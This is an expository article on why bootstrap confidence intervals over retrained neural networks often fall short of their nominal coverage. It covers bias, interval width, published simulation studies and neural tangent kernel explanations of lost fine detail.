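# Why bootstrap confidence intervals over retrained neural networks often miss the truth, and how coverage can be restored

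## What does a bootstrap interval over retrained networks claim?

The bootstrap is a method for judging how far off an estimate might be, using only the data that produced it. The analyst draws many new datasets at random from the original, recomputes the estimate on each, and uses the spread of the results to measure the uncertainty. The method is most useful when no textbook formula gives an error bar, as with the output of a neural network.

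A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them gradually, over many passes through a set of examples, until the network's outputs are close to the recorded outcomes. The trained network then turns any input $x$, such as a house's size and age, into a prediction, such as its price. It should learn the true function $f(x)$, the average outcome at $x$ in the whole population, which here is the average price of all houses of that size and age. To indicate how far a prediction may be from $f(x)$, people often retrain the network tens of times or more on resampled data and report the range of the new predictions at $x$ as a 95% interval. Such intervals often contain $f(x)$ in fewer than 95% of cases.

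### Resamples in place of new samples

Ideally, a researcher would collect several thousand fresh datasets of the same size from the population and train a new network on each, but this is impractical. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed treating the sample of $n$ observations as if it were the whole population, with probability $1/n$ on each observation. The bootstrap draws $n$ observations from the sample with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and computes the estimate on this resample. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of estimates, which is used in place of the distribution that fresh datasets would have given.

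The bootstrap relies on the plug-in principle, which Hesterberg (2014) describes in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* as substituting an estimate for something unknown. Statisticians routinely do this with single numbers, for instance when they use the sample's standard deviation in the formula for the standard error of a mean. The bootstrap instead substitutes an estimate of the entire population distribution, and draws resamples from it as the data were drawn from the population.

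In one of Hesterberg's examples, a student timed the commercials in ten half-hours of television and got a mean of 9.21 minutes. Ten thousand resamples of those ten numbers gave means with a standard deviation of 0.416, and the middle 95% of them ran from 8.38 to 9.99. These means center on the sample mean of 9.21 rather than the true mean, and drawing more resamples would not change that. The bootstrap uses the gap between the resampled and original estimates to approximate the gap between the original estimate and the truth.

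This substitution becomes exact as the data grow, but only under certain conditions. *Assessing and Improving Neural Network Predictions by the Bootstrap Algorithm* (Paass, 1992) names two of them: the estimate must converge to the truth, and the distribution of the estimates must depend smoothly on the distribution of the data. A sample mean meets both conditions, but the largest value in a sample does not, and the bootstrap is useless for it. Neither condition is guaranteed for a trained network, whose weights come from a long and partly random search.

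### From resamples to an interval

For a network and one input $x$, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Train the network on all $n$ examples and record its prediction $\hat f(x)$.
2. Draw $n$ examples from the training data with replacement. A given example stays out of the resample with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, which is about 37% for large $n$.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the resample, usually with a new random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data.
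4. Record the new network's prediction at $x$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 some number $B$ of times, and form an interval from the $B$ predictions.

*Bootstrap estimation*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides by Jaques, gives this recipe for trained models in general, using the 5th and 95th percentiles of the predictions as the ends of a 90% interval. The slides list "very few meaningful finite-sample guarantees" among the drawbacks.

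Step 2 has several versions. The pairs bootstrap resamples whole examples, input and outcome together. The residual bootstrap, which Efron's paper already contains for regression, keeps the inputs fixed. It draws with replacement from the fitted errors $y_i - \hat f(x_i)$, adds the draws to the fitted values and retrains on these new outcomes. That makes sense if the noise has the same distribution at every input. The wild bootstrap, which Paass also describes, relaxes this assumption by giving each example random noise whose size matches that example's own fitted error. The parametric bootstrap draws new outcomes from a fitted probability model. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2022) does this with networks that output a mean and a noise variance for every input, drawing new outcomes from the corresponding normal distribution.

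All the versions that keep the inputs fixed depend on the first network. Its fitted function serves as the truth in the simulation, and if it follows its training data too closely, its errors on that data are smaller than the real noise. The pairs bootstrap avoids this dependence but leaves about a third of the examples out of each network's training set. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, therefore give every example a random positive weight instead of resampling, so that each network still trains on all of them.

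Step 5 has versions too. The simplest takes $\hat f(x)$, or the average of the $B$ predictions, plus and minus 1.96 times their standard deviation. The percentile interval runs from the 2.5% quantile of the resampled predictions, $q_{0.025}$, to the 97.5% quantile, $q_{0.975}$. The basic interval follows the plug-in logic more literally. If the resampled prediction minus the original one lies between two bounds in 95% of resamples, suppose that the original prediction minus the truth lies between the same bounds, and solve for the truth. The result is

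$$\left(2\hat f(x) - q_{0.975},\;\; 2\hat f(x) - q_{0.025}\right),$$

which is the percentile interval reflected around $\hat f(x)$. For one skewed sample with mean 16.5, Hesterberg gets a percentile interval from 10.1 to 25.4 and a basic interval from 7.6 to 22.9, so the choice can matter a good deal.

The choice between the percentile and basic intervals matters most when the estimate is biased, meaning off in one direction on average. Suppose a training procedure overshoots the truth by 1 on average, and retraining on resamples overshoots the original prediction by another 1. On average, the percentile interval then sits 2 too high and the basic interval sits in the right place. Hesterberg still advises against the basic interval because it is asymmetric in the wrong direction for skewed data. Its advantage under bias also depends on the resampled networks repeating the overshoot. If they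 don't, both intervals sit 1 too high.

### Which truth, and how often

The 95% describes a procedure. According to Sluijterman and colleagues, if we repeated the entire experiment infinitely many times, sampling data, training and building the interval each time, 95% of the intervals should contain $f(x)$. This 95% is the nominal level. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the interval does contain $f(x)$, and under-coverage means that this share is below the nominal level.

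A confidence interval is meant to contain $f(x)$. A prediction interval is meant to contain a new observation $y$ at $x$, such as the price of one particular house, and must be wider to allow for the noise in $y$ as well. People confuse the two, but testing one reveals little about the other. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 and the network's prediction has standard deviation 0.2, which someone mistakenly estimates as 0.1. With no bias and normal errors, the 95% confidence interval then covers $f(x)$ 67% of the time, while the 95% prediction interval still covers new observations 94.7% of the time because most of its width comes from the noise.

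Coverage can also be pointwise, meaning at a given $x$, or average, meaning the mean over a range of inputs. Average coverage can hide failures. If 95% intervals always contain the truth at 95% of inputs and never at the other 5%, their average coverage is exactly 95%. Most tests report averages, since measuring pointwise coverage requires knowing $f$ and repeating the whole experiment many times.

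Some bootstrap error bars describe a network's score rather than $f(x)$. In *Estimating Neural Network's Performance with Bootstrap*, Michelucci and Venturini (2021) train a network once, then resample the validation set (examples not used in training) and recompute the mean squared error on each resample, 1,800 times in one example. This takes little compute because nothing is retrained. The interval is for that one network's score on examples like those in the validation set. It leaves out how the score would vary with other training data or another seed. To measure that variation, Michelucci and Venturini recommend repeated splitting and retraining. Bootstrap error bars on benchmark scores are often of the kind that skips retraining. The intervals discussed below all involve retraining.

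### Three parts of the error

The prediction depends on the training set $D$ and on the random seed $\gamma$, so write it $\hat f_{D,\gamma}(x)$. Let $\bar f_D(x)$ be its average over seeds with the data held fixed, and $\bar f(x)$ its average over both datasets and seeds. Then

$$\hat f_{D,\gamma}(x) - f(x) = \underbrace{\bar f(x) - f(x)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\bar f_D(x) - \bar f(x)}_{\text{data part}} + \underbrace{\hat f_{D,\gamma}(x) - \bar f_D(x)}_{\text{training-run part}}.$$

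The bias is a fixed number at each $x$. The other two parts are random with mean zero, and their variances are the data variance and the training-run variance. Squaring and averaging makes the cross terms vanish, which leaves

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{data variance} + \text{training-run variance}.$$

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) use this split in *Position*, calling the training-run part "procedural". They stress that a network can be biased even if it is flexible enough to represent $f$. Finite data and the constraints that training uses to keep a network from fitting noise are enough to pull the average prediction away from $f(x)$. Sluijterman and colleagues instead write the error as a data part plus a training-run part, both with mean zero, so their proof that their intervals cover at least as often as stated assumes unbiased networks.

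In a deep ensemble, several networks train on the same data with different seeds, so their spread reflects only the variation between training runs. In a bootstrapped ensemble, each network has its own resample and normally its own seed, so the spread also includes the bootstrap's approximation of the variation from sampling the data. Jain and Bates split their bootstrap measure of uncertainty in the same way, into a resampling term and a seed term, whose sizes vary from task to task. A bias shared by all the networks shifts every prediction by the same amount and doesn't change the spread.

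The right width for the interval also depends on which prediction it is for. If the final estimate is the average of $M$ networks trained on the same data, its variance is the data variance plus only $1/M$ of the training-run variance, as Sluijterman and colleagues point out. An interval based on the spread of single networks is then too wide.

### From bias and width to coverage

All this fits into one formula. Let the estimate at $x$ have bias $b$ and standard deviation $s$ over repetitions of the whole experiment, and let its errors follow a normal distribution. The estimate equals $f(x) + b + sZ$, with $Z$ a standard normal variable. Suppose the interval is the estimate plus and minus $1.96\,r s$, where $r$ is the ratio of the standard deviation the interval uses to the correct one. The interval contains $f(x)$ when $b + sZ$ lies between $-1.96\,rs$ and $1.96\,rs$. Dividing by $s$ gives

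$$\text{coverage} = \Phi\!\left(1.96\,r - \frac{b}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(-1.96\,r - \frac{b}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With $b = 0$ and $r = 1$ this is 95%. Three other cases show how it goes wrong:

- **Bias as large as the standard deviation, correct width** ($b/s = 1$, $r = 1$): $\Phi(0.96) - \Phi(-2.96)$, or 83%.
- **No bias, 30% too narrow** ($b = 0$, $r = 0.7$): $\Phi(1.37) - \Phi(-1.37)$, again 83%.
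- **Both at once** ($b/s = 1$, $r = 0.7$): $\Phi(0.37) - \Phi(-2.37)$, or 64%.

So a measured coverage of 83% does not reveal which fault produced it, and the faults compound. A few more values:

| $b/s$ | $r = 0.7$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 1.41$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 95% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 | 64% | 83% | 96% |
| 2 | 26% | 48% | 78% |

A bias of half a standard deviation lowers coverage by only three points, but coverage drops quickly beyond that. Coverage depends on the ratio of $b$ to $s$, so a bias that is tiny in absolute terms can still cause poor coverage if $s$ is even smaller. More training data usually shrinks $s$, and if the bias shrinks more slowly, coverage gets worse even as the network improves.

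An ordinary setup can fall in the right-hand column. Suppose the estimate is an average of many networks trained on the same data, data variance and training-run variance are equal, and the error bar is the spread of a bootstrapped ensemble. If the bootstrap imitates the data part correctly, the interval has twice the right variance, so $r = 1.41$ and coverage is 99%. With a bias of one standard deviation, coverage is 96%, which would look like a success in a test of the method. The interval's extra width has offset the bias, but nothing ensures that it will do so at the next input or on the next dataset.

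The formula treats $r$ as fixed, but in a real experiment $r$ changes from one repetition to the next because a standard deviation computed from ten networks is quite uncertain. Replacing 1.96 with the larger multiplier from Student's $t$-distribution accounts for that uncertainty but does not correct bias.

### First uses on networks

In 1992 Paass tested the bootstrap on networks with eight yes-or-no inputs, using 100 noisy training examples and 30 resamples. Across all 256 possible inputs, his 50% intervals contained the true value in 43% to 47% of cases and his 80% intervals in 70% to 77%, depending on the size of the network. These cases are far from 256 independent trials because they all came from one training set. Tibshirani (1996), in *A Comparison of Some Error Estimates for Neural Network Models*, compared the bootstrap with methods that derive a standard error from a formula,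 and found that the bootstrap did best, partly because retraining captures the variation due to the starting weights. Heskes (1997), in *Practical confidence and prediction intervals*, trained one network on each of 20 to 50 resamples, stopped each when its error on the left-out 37% of the examples began to rise, and built the confidence interval from the spread around the networks' average. He noted that networks are biased, for example because they flatten sharp peaks, but assumed the bias was negligible next to the variance because he knew no way to handle it. He wrote that this assumption makes the confidence intervals in general "too liberal", that is, too narrow. In 2000 Franke and Neumann, in *Bootstrapping Neural Networks*, showed that the bootstrap is consistent for the distribution of a network's estimated parameters, a result that applies in the limit of ever more data.

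## How far does coverage fall short in tests?

For finite datasets, researchers have to measure coverage by simulation, because nobody knows $f(x)$ for real data. They choose a function to serve as the truth, generate a noisy dataset from it, train the networks and build an interval at each test input. They repeat this with fresh datasets and count how often the interval at each input contains $f(x)$.

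Measuring coverage takes a lot of computation because every repetition includes a full bootstrap. A hundred repetitions with 2,500 resamples each require training 250,000 networks for a single setting. Even then, if the true coverage at some $x$ is 80%, the measured coverage has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

A more common check, which takes less computation, uses real data. The researcher sets some examples aside before training and counts how many of their outcomes fall inside the intervals. This checks only prediction intervals, because the held-out outcomes are noisy observations. It also checks them only on average, since each input usually occurs once, with one outcome and one training set. Papadopoulos, Edwards and Murray pointed out in *Confidence Estimation Methods for Neural Networks* (2000) that such a count responds only to the average size of the intervals. A method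 can therefore get the overall count right even if its intervals are not wider where predictions are poor and narrower where they are good, as useful intervals should be.

### Eight benchmarks with a known truth

Sluijterman and colleagues used eight standard regression datasets, such as Boston house prices and concrete strength, to simulate data that resembled real problems but had a known truth. For each dataset, they trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict the outcome and used its output as the true function $f(x)$. They trained a second forest on the squared errors of the first and used its output as the noise variance at each input. From these two functions they drew 100 new sets of outcomes for the real inputs, trained small networks with three hidden layers on each set, and built 80% confidence intervals by several methods.

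For every test input they computed the coverage $c(x)$ over the 100 datasets, and then a Brier score, which is the average over the test inputs of

$$(c(x) - 0.8)^2.$$

A perfect score is 0. Intervals that never contain the truth score 0.64 and intervals that always contain it score 0.04, so any score above 0.04 means that coverage is too low at some inputs. Since $(c-0.8)^2 \le 0.64 - 0.6c$ for any coverage $c$ between 0 and 1, the average coverage is at most $(0.64 - \text{score})/0.6$.

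A bootstrapped ensemble, which Sluijterman and colleagues call the naive bootstrap, scored between 0.086 and 0.62. The table compares it with deep ensembles. The last three columns are calculated from the scores, widths and prediction errors in their paper.

| Dataset | Score, deep ensemble | Score, naive bootstrap | Highest possible average coverage, naive | Half-width, naive | Minimum typical error of the center, naive |
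|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.11 | 0.18 | 77% | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Concrete | 0.082 | 0.33 | 52% | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| Energy | 0.067 | 0.37 | 45% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Kin8nm | 0.0063 | 0.62 | 3% | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Naval | 0.036 | 0.59 | 8% | 0.0006 | 0.012 |
| Power | 0.12 | 0.33 | 52% | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Yacht | 0.14 | 0.22 | 70% | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Wine | 0.026 | 0.086 | 92% | 0.34 | 0.20 |

On Kin8nm and Naval, the naive 80% intervals almost never contained the truth. Their width was not the main problem. On Kin8nm they averaged 0.12 wide, while the deep ensembles' intervals averaged 0.14 and had nearly the right coverage.

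The naive bootstrap's intervals missed the truth because their centers were too far from it, as the last column shows. A method's mean squared error against noisy outcomes is the noise variance plus the mean squared distance of its prediction from $f(x)$. The noise is the same for both methods, so the naive bootstrap's mean squared distance is at least the amount by which its error exceeds the deep ensemble's. The column gives the square root of that excess. On Kin8nm the naive prediction was typically at least 0.19 from the truth, or about three times the interval's half-width, and on Naval it was at least about twenty half-widths away. The scores are much better where the center's error is smaller than the half-width, as on Boston and Wine.

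Random scatter cannot explain the Kin8nm result. If the centers had been unbiased, with a typical error of 0.19 around $f(x)$, intervals with a half-width of 0.06 would still have contained the truth about a quarter of the time. Coverage was 3% or less, so the centers were biased, missing in the same direction in dataset after dataset.

The reason for the large bias is less clear. Sluijterman and colleagues attribute the larger errors to resampling, which effectively gives each network less data. That is unlikely to be the full explanation for Kin8nm, because losing 37% of its 8,192 examples should not raise the prediction error from 0.22 to 0.29. The paper also doesn't describe how it built its naive interval, beyond citing Efron and Heskes. The experiment shows that a bootstrap over retrained networks can fail almost completely, but it doesn't establish that 3% is typical. Sluijterman and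 colleagues were also testing their own method, which adds the data variance missing from a deep ensemble and scored 0.008 to 0.11.

The same experiment shows that checking prediction intervals reveals little about confidence intervals. On Power, the 80% prediction intervals from deep ensembles scored 0.0007, so their coverage was typically within 3 points of 80% at each input. The confidence intervals from the same networks scored 0.12, so their coverage was typically off by about 35 points. As in the earlier example, the noise in $y$ kept this problem from showing up in the prediction intervals.

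### A comparison run by a competitor

In *Confidence Interval Construction and Conditional Variance Estimation with Dense ReLU Networks*, Madrid Padilla et al. (2025) compared three bootstraps with their own interval, which allows for bias. They chose five true functions with 2 to 10 inputs and generated 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 examples from each. They ran each setting on 100 datasets, checked the intervals at 100 new inputs each time, and reported only average coverage.

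Their "standard bootstrap" is the pairs bootstrap with 2,500 resamples and an interval taken from the quantiles of the predictions. Their "naive bootstrap" differs from the method of the same name in Sluijterman's experiment. It is a residual bootstrap on split data that fits the mean on one quarter of the examples and the noise variance on another, simulates outcomes for the inputs of a third quarter, and retrains on those. The third competitor, NeuBoots, is a fast approximation by Shin and colleagues that puts random weights on blocks of data. The ranges below cover all 15 combinations of function and sample size.

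| Nominal level | Residual bootstrap, split data | Pairs bootstrap | NeuBoots | Their own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33–53% | 77–97% | 78–89% | 90–92% |
| 95% | 13–39% | 53–96% | 50–95% | 95–96% |
| 99% | 15–45% | 45–97% | 46–98% | 99–100% |

At the 90% level, the pairs bootstrap had a median coverage of 84%. This 6-point shortfall is close to what Paass found in 1992 with far smaller networks. The residual bootstrap had much lower coverage and much narrower intervals. For the first function with 20,000 examples, its intervals spanned 6% of the range of $f$ on average, compared with 23% for the pairs bootstrap.

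The other two rows are hard to believe. For the third function with 20,000 examples, the pairs bootstrap covered 89% at the 90% level, 54% at 95% and 45% at 99%, and its intervals got narrower as the nominal level rose. This can't happen with quantiles of one set of resampled predictions, because the range from the 0.5% to the 99.5% quantile always includes the range from the 5% to the 95% quantile, so coverage can't fall as the level rises. Chance is not a good explanation for a 35-point drop over 100 datasets. Something other than the level must have changed between the runs, and Madrid Padilla and colleagues don't comment on it.

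Another problem is that the researchers who ran the comparison also designed the method that performed best. They trained NeuBoots with a different optimizer from the one they describe for their own networks, and the residual bootstrap learned each function from only a quarter of the data. These problems do not invalidate the shortfall at the 90% level, but they make figures such as 45% poor evidence of how the pairs bootstrap behaves in general.

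### Prediction intervals that cover too much

By contrast, Contarino, Schubert Kabban and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing Prediction Intervals with Neural Networks*, found that bootstrap prediction intervals usually covered more than their target. They used eleven real datasets, including Kin8nm, Naval and the other six above. They set aside 100 random examples, built 95% prediction intervals from the rest, and repeated this ten times. With 500 resamples, the intervals covered 96.9% to 100% of the held-out outcomes on ten datasets and 93.9% on the largest, which had 515,345 examples. Increasing the number of resamples from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

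The interval is the average prediction plus and minus 1.96 times

$$\sqrt{\text{spread variance} + \text{estimated noise variance}}.$$

The spread variance is the variance of the resampled networks' predictions at that input. Contarino and colleagues estimate the noise variance by taking each network's squared errors on the examples its resample left out and averaging them over the networks.

The formula counts some of the error twice. A network's error on an unseen example already includes the network's own bias and variance as well as the noise in $y$, and the formula then adds the variance across networks again. The averaged prediction also has little training-run variance left.

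Suppose the noise variance is 1, the data variance and training-run variance are 0.2 each, and there is no bias. The left-out errors then have a mean square of about 1.4. Adding the spread of 0.4 gives 1.8, while the true mean squared error of the averaged prediction is about 1.2. The interval is 22% too wide and covers 98.4% instead of 95%, about the excess that Contarino and colleagues found. The left-out errors also contain the squared bias, so this interval widens when the networks are biased, while a confidence interval computed from the spread alone does not. This difference explains much of why bootstraps can reach their stated coverage in one kind of test and fall far below it in the other.

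The double count can't be the only cause, though. Papadopoulos and colleagues subtracted the estimated model variance from the squared errors before estimating the noise, and their bootstrap prediction intervals still covered more than the nominal 95% on all four datasets. They used 20 networks per interval and suspected that a larger ensemble would have done better. Part of the excess may arise because the spread is that of single networks, each trained on about 63% of the distinct examples, while the interval is centered on the average of all 20.

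On Kin8nm, Contarino's bootstrap intervals extended about 0.17 either side of the prediction and contained 99% of the real outcomes. Bootstrapped networks can therefore predict that dataset well. This is another reason to suspect that the near-zero coverage in Sluijterman's simulation came partly from the setup of the simulation or the naive ensemble.

### Error bars on the inside of the proton

To predict what happens when protons collide, particle physicists need to know how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum, which they describe with parton distribution functions. The NNPDF collaboration represents these functions with neural networks and gets its error bars from the Monte Carlo replica method. The collaboration makes many copies of the measured data, adds random noise matching the known experimental errors to each copy, fits a network to each, and takes the spread of the fits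 as the uncertainty.

This is close to a parametric bootstrap, except that the physicists add noise to the measurements, which are already noisy, rather than to the fitted values. Physicists can test coverage with a closure test, in which they generate the data from a known parton distribution and check how often the fitted error bars contain that distribution.

In *A critical study of the Monte Carlo replica method*, Costantini, Madigan and colleagues (2024) tested the replicas differently, by asking whether their spread agrees with a Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution that Bayes' theorem assigns to the unknown quantities given the data. They proved that the two agree when the predictions are linear in those quantities and the prior is uniform and broad enough, and that they generally differ otherwise. They then measured the difference in a simplified fit that described the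 parton distributions by linear interpolation between points, without neural networks.

The two methods agreed perfectly on data from electrons and similar particles scattering off protons, where the predictions are linear in the parton distributions. In proton-proton collisions, the distributions enter the predictions squared because two protons are involved. With proton-proton data alone, the replica method gave uncertainties up to about 90% too small for partons that carry a small fraction of the proton's momentum. With both kinds of data, they were up to about 60% too small. At medium and large momentum fractions, the methods agreed well in all the fits.

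These percentages compare interval widths with those of a Bayesian posterior, which has no guaranteed coverage either. If the posterior's width were correct and the fit unbiased, a 95% interval that is 60% too narrow would cover the true value 57% of the time, and one that is 90% too narrow would cover it 16% of the time.

Costantini (2026), in *Propagating data noise through the fit*, worked out where the gap comes from. Take a model with one adjustable parameter $\theta$. At the best fit, let $J_a$ be the slope of the $a$-th prediction as $\theta$ changes, $H_a$ its curvature, and $e_a$ the prediction minus the measurement. For small noise of equal size in every measurement, and with no prior preference among values of $\theta$,

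$$\frac{\text{replica variance}}{\text{posterior variance}} = \frac{\sum_a J_a^2}{\sum_a J_a^2 + \sum_a e_a H_a}.$$

The ratio is 1 if the model is linear, because then every $H_a$ is zero, or if it fits the data perfectly. If the model is curved and fits poorly, the replicas can spread too little or too much, depending on the sign of $\sum_a e_a H_a$.

As an extreme case, suppose the model predicts $\theta^2$ and the single measurement is $-1$, because of noise or because the model is wrong. No $\theta$ gives a negative prediction, so the best fit is $\theta = 0$. Small extra noise moves the measurement to $-0.9$ or $-1.1$, but the best fit stays at 0. The replicas therefore show no uncertainty, although values of $\theta$ near 0 fit the measurement almost as well.

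In Costantini's second example, where the predictions lie on a circle, the error bar is too wide when the measured point is inside the circle and too narrow when it is outside. The formula's derivation assumes that every refit starts from the same weights and reaches an exact minimum. NNPDF's fits stop early, when the error on held-out data stops improving, so the formula applies to them only loosely. Costantini leaves evaluating it in a full NNPDF fit as the next step.

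### Narrow, misplaced or too wide

A simulated test could show directly why coverage falls short. At each $x$, it gives the average distance $b$ of the interval's center from $f(x)$, the standard deviation $s$ of the centers over the repetitions, and the standard deviation $rs$ that the interval uses, all of which appear in the coverage formula. Most published results include only coverage and average width, so the reader has to work out the rest.

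Intervals are misplaced when the network doesn't suit the function it has to learn. Sluijterman and colleagues tracked one network's errors at 28 Boston test inputs over the 100 simulated datasets. The errors looked normally distributed but were often not centered on zero. The true function there was a forest of shallow trees, whose output changes in steps, and networks tend to smooth out steps.

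Sluijterman and colleagues also reran part of the experiment using a trained neural network as the truth, with the same design as the networks under test. The score for 90% intervals from deep ensembles on Boston fell to 0.031, from 0.11 in a comparable run with the forest as the truth, and the scores on Concrete and Energy also fell by more than half. A coverage figure therefore depends a good deal on the truth the tester picks. The network's design matters too. They chose three hidden layers because a single layer gave a much larger bias.

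Retraining on simulated outcomes may also explain why some intervals are too narrow. In the residual bootstrap of Madrid Padilla and colleagues, the retrained networks learn from outcomes simulated from a fitted network, whose function may be easier to learn than the original one. If so, their predictions would vary less than those of networks trained on fresh data.

Bootstrap intervals can also be wide. When Madrid Padilla and colleagues built 95% confidence intervals for the logarithm of California house values, the residual bootstrap gave the longest intervals of any method, averaging 2.11, against 0.96 for the pairs bootstrap and 0.53 for their own method. Converted back to house values, an interval of length 2.11 has an upper end about eight times its lower end. Nobody knows the true $f(x)$ for these houses, so coverage can't be checked and the shortest intervals are not necessarily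 the best.

Intervals are too wide when their width includes errors that their center doesn't have, as with the double count in Contarino's intervals. Contarino and colleagues also tried 54 network designs on each of the ten non-image datasets. Larger, better-fitting networks generally gave bootstrap prediction intervals with higher coverage than small, poorly fitting ones. On the Energy data, however, coverage was highest for the designs with the smallest and the largest errors.

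Extra width can make up for poor coverage in part of the data. Of Contarino's 1,000 Boston test cases, 81 were in neighborhoods along the Charles River, where houses cost more. The bootstrap prediction intervals covered 95.1% of those cases and 98.7% of the others. Two competing methods that set their widths from errors on left-out data covered close to 95% of all cases, but only 79% and 86% of those along the river.

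## Why does retraining on resampled data not reveal the bias?

The bootstrap imitates the whole experiment, so in principle it should reproduce the bias too. This is how the basic interval canceled the bias in the earlier example of a repeated overshoot. But neural networks mostly err by losing part of the true function, typically its sharp peaks and fine detail. If the bootstrap simulates data from the first network's predictions, the simulated data lack that detail too, so a retrained network can't lose it again. The gap between the two networks is therefore smaller than the gap between the first network and the truth.

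### Where the bias comes from

Several features of ordinary training pull the average prediction away from $f(x)$. A weight penalty adds a term to the training error that grows with the size of the weights, which favors functions that vary gently. Early stopping ends training before the network has fitted the noise, and usually before it has finished fitting the signal. Networks learn broad trends long before fine detail, so stopping early mostly leaves out detail. A limited number of examples also can't determine every detail of a function.

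One approximation covers all of these. A training step on one example changes the weights, which shifts the prediction at every other input too. The neural tangent kernel measures the size of that shift. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$ and weights $w_j$, it is

$$K(x,x') = \sum_j \frac{\partial \hat f(x)}{\partial w_j}\,\frac{\partial \hat f(x')}{\partial w_j},$$

which is large when the same weights push both predictions in the same direction. In an ordinary network the kernel changes during training. In a very wide network each weight barely moves, so the kernel stays almost constant and the outputs change linearly with the weights, as *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) showed.

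With a constant kernel and squared-error training, the network becomes a linear smoother. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the recorded outcomes, with weights that depend only on the inputs, plus a contribution from the network's random starting weights. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2023) gives the exact form for a wide network trained to convergence with a penalty on the distance from its starting weights. The trained network's function is the untrained network's function plus a kernel ridge regression (a standard penalized curve fit) on the difference between the recorded outcomes and the untrained network's predictions.

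The kernel also splits the true function into components, much as a sound splits into tones:

$$f(x) = \sum_k a_k\,\phi_k(x).$$

Each component $\phi_k$ has an eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, which sets how fast the network learns it. According to *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020), the unlearned part of a component shrinks by the factor $e^{-\lambda_k t}$ after training time $t$. Leaving the starting function aside, the network has then recovered a share

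$$s_k = 1 - e^{-\lambda_k t}$$

of it. When the share reaches 80% for one component, it is only 20% for a component whose eigenvalue is seven times smaller, and 1.6% if the eigenvalue is a hundred times smaller. The large eigenvalues belong to slowly varying functions, as *Fast Training of Sinusoidal Neural Fields via Scaling Initialization* (2024) notes, so early stopping sacrifices fine detail first. *GAC-PINN* (2026) describes the same exponentially slow convergence as a limitation of networks that solve differential equations.

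Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, worked out the shares for weight penalties and limited data. The prediction, averaged over datasets, contains $s_k a_k$ of each component, with

$$s_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k + \kappa}.$$

The threshold $\kappa$ rises with the penalty and falls as the number of examples $n$ grows. Simon and colleagues proved that the learned shares of all the components add up to $n$ without a penalty, and to less than $n$ with one. With a hundred examples, the network can therefore learn at most a hundred components fully, or two hundred by half.

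Suppose the eigenvalues fall as $1/k^2$ and there is no penalty. With 100 examples, the network recovers 80% of component 32 and 20% of component 127. With 200 examples, these shares rise to 94% and 50%, but the network recovers only 20% of component 254. More data lets the network learn finer detail, but even finer detail remains mostly unlearned.

Simon and colleagues tested their formula on networks with four hidden layers of 500 units each, trained on artificial problems and small image-classification tasks. The measured shares agreed well with the predicted ones, and in one experiment they still did when the layers were only 20 units wide. The formula also shows that the bias can be severe, for example with the parity function, which depends on whether an odd or even number of $d$ yes-or-no inputs are "yes". For odd $d$, a wide fully connected network trained on $n$ examples recovers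 at most a share $n/2^{d-1}$ of this function. With 21 inputs and 10,000 examples, that is less than 1%, even if the data contain no noise.

Real networks differ from this picture because their kernels change during training. *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* (2019) points out that finite networks can efficiently learn some simple functions that the fixed kernel can't. The exact shares in an ordinary network are therefore unknown. But the case against the bootstrap requires only that training loses part of the function and that retraining on what remains loses less.

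### What the retrained networks recover

Suppose a single component contributes 1 to $f(x)$, and a penalty or early stopping makes the network recover a share $s$ of it. (The letter $s$ now stands for this share, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the estimate.) The average prediction over datasets is $s$, so the true bias is $-(1-s)$.

The residual and parametric bootstraps draw their new outcomes from the fitted network, in which the component has size $s$ on average. Retraining recovers the share $s$ of that, which is $s^2$. The bootstrap estimates the bias as the average retrained prediction minus the original one:

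$$s^2 - s = s \times \bigl[-(1-s)\bigr].$$

The estimate is only $s$ times the true bias, so it captures the smallest fraction where the network has learned least.

| | $s = 0.8$ | $s = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 1 |
| Original prediction | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Center of the percentile interval | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Center of the basic interval | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| True bias | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| Bootstrap estimate of the bias | −0.16 | −0.16 |

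The last row is the same in both columns, although one bias is four times the other. An analyst who gets −0.16 can't tell whether the network has nearly learned the component or nearly missed it. The estimate is largest in magnitude at $s = 0.5$, where it is a quarter of the component's size, while the true bias can be as large as the whole component.

The center of the percentile interval has a larger error than the original prediction, $1-s^2$ instead of $1-s$, because it has lost some of the component's detail twice. The basic interval reduces the error to $(1-s)^2$, which is a large improvement at $s = 0.8$ and a modest one at $s = 0.2$.

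Suppose that $\sigma = 0.1$ in the first case and that the bootstrap gets the width exactly right, so that every 95% interval extends 0.196 on either side of its center. An interval centered on the original prediction then covers the truth 48% of the time, the percentile interval 2%, and the basic interval 88%.

In the second case all three intervals practically never cover the truth. A linear smoother shrinks the noise in a component by the same factor as the signal, so $\sigma$ falls from 0.1 to 0.025 while the bias grows from 0.2 to 0.8. Simon and colleagues also found that the standard deviation of each learned component is proportional to the share of it that is learned. The components that cause the most bias therefore add the least spread. At a real input, other components also add spread, sometimes enough for the interval to cover the truth.

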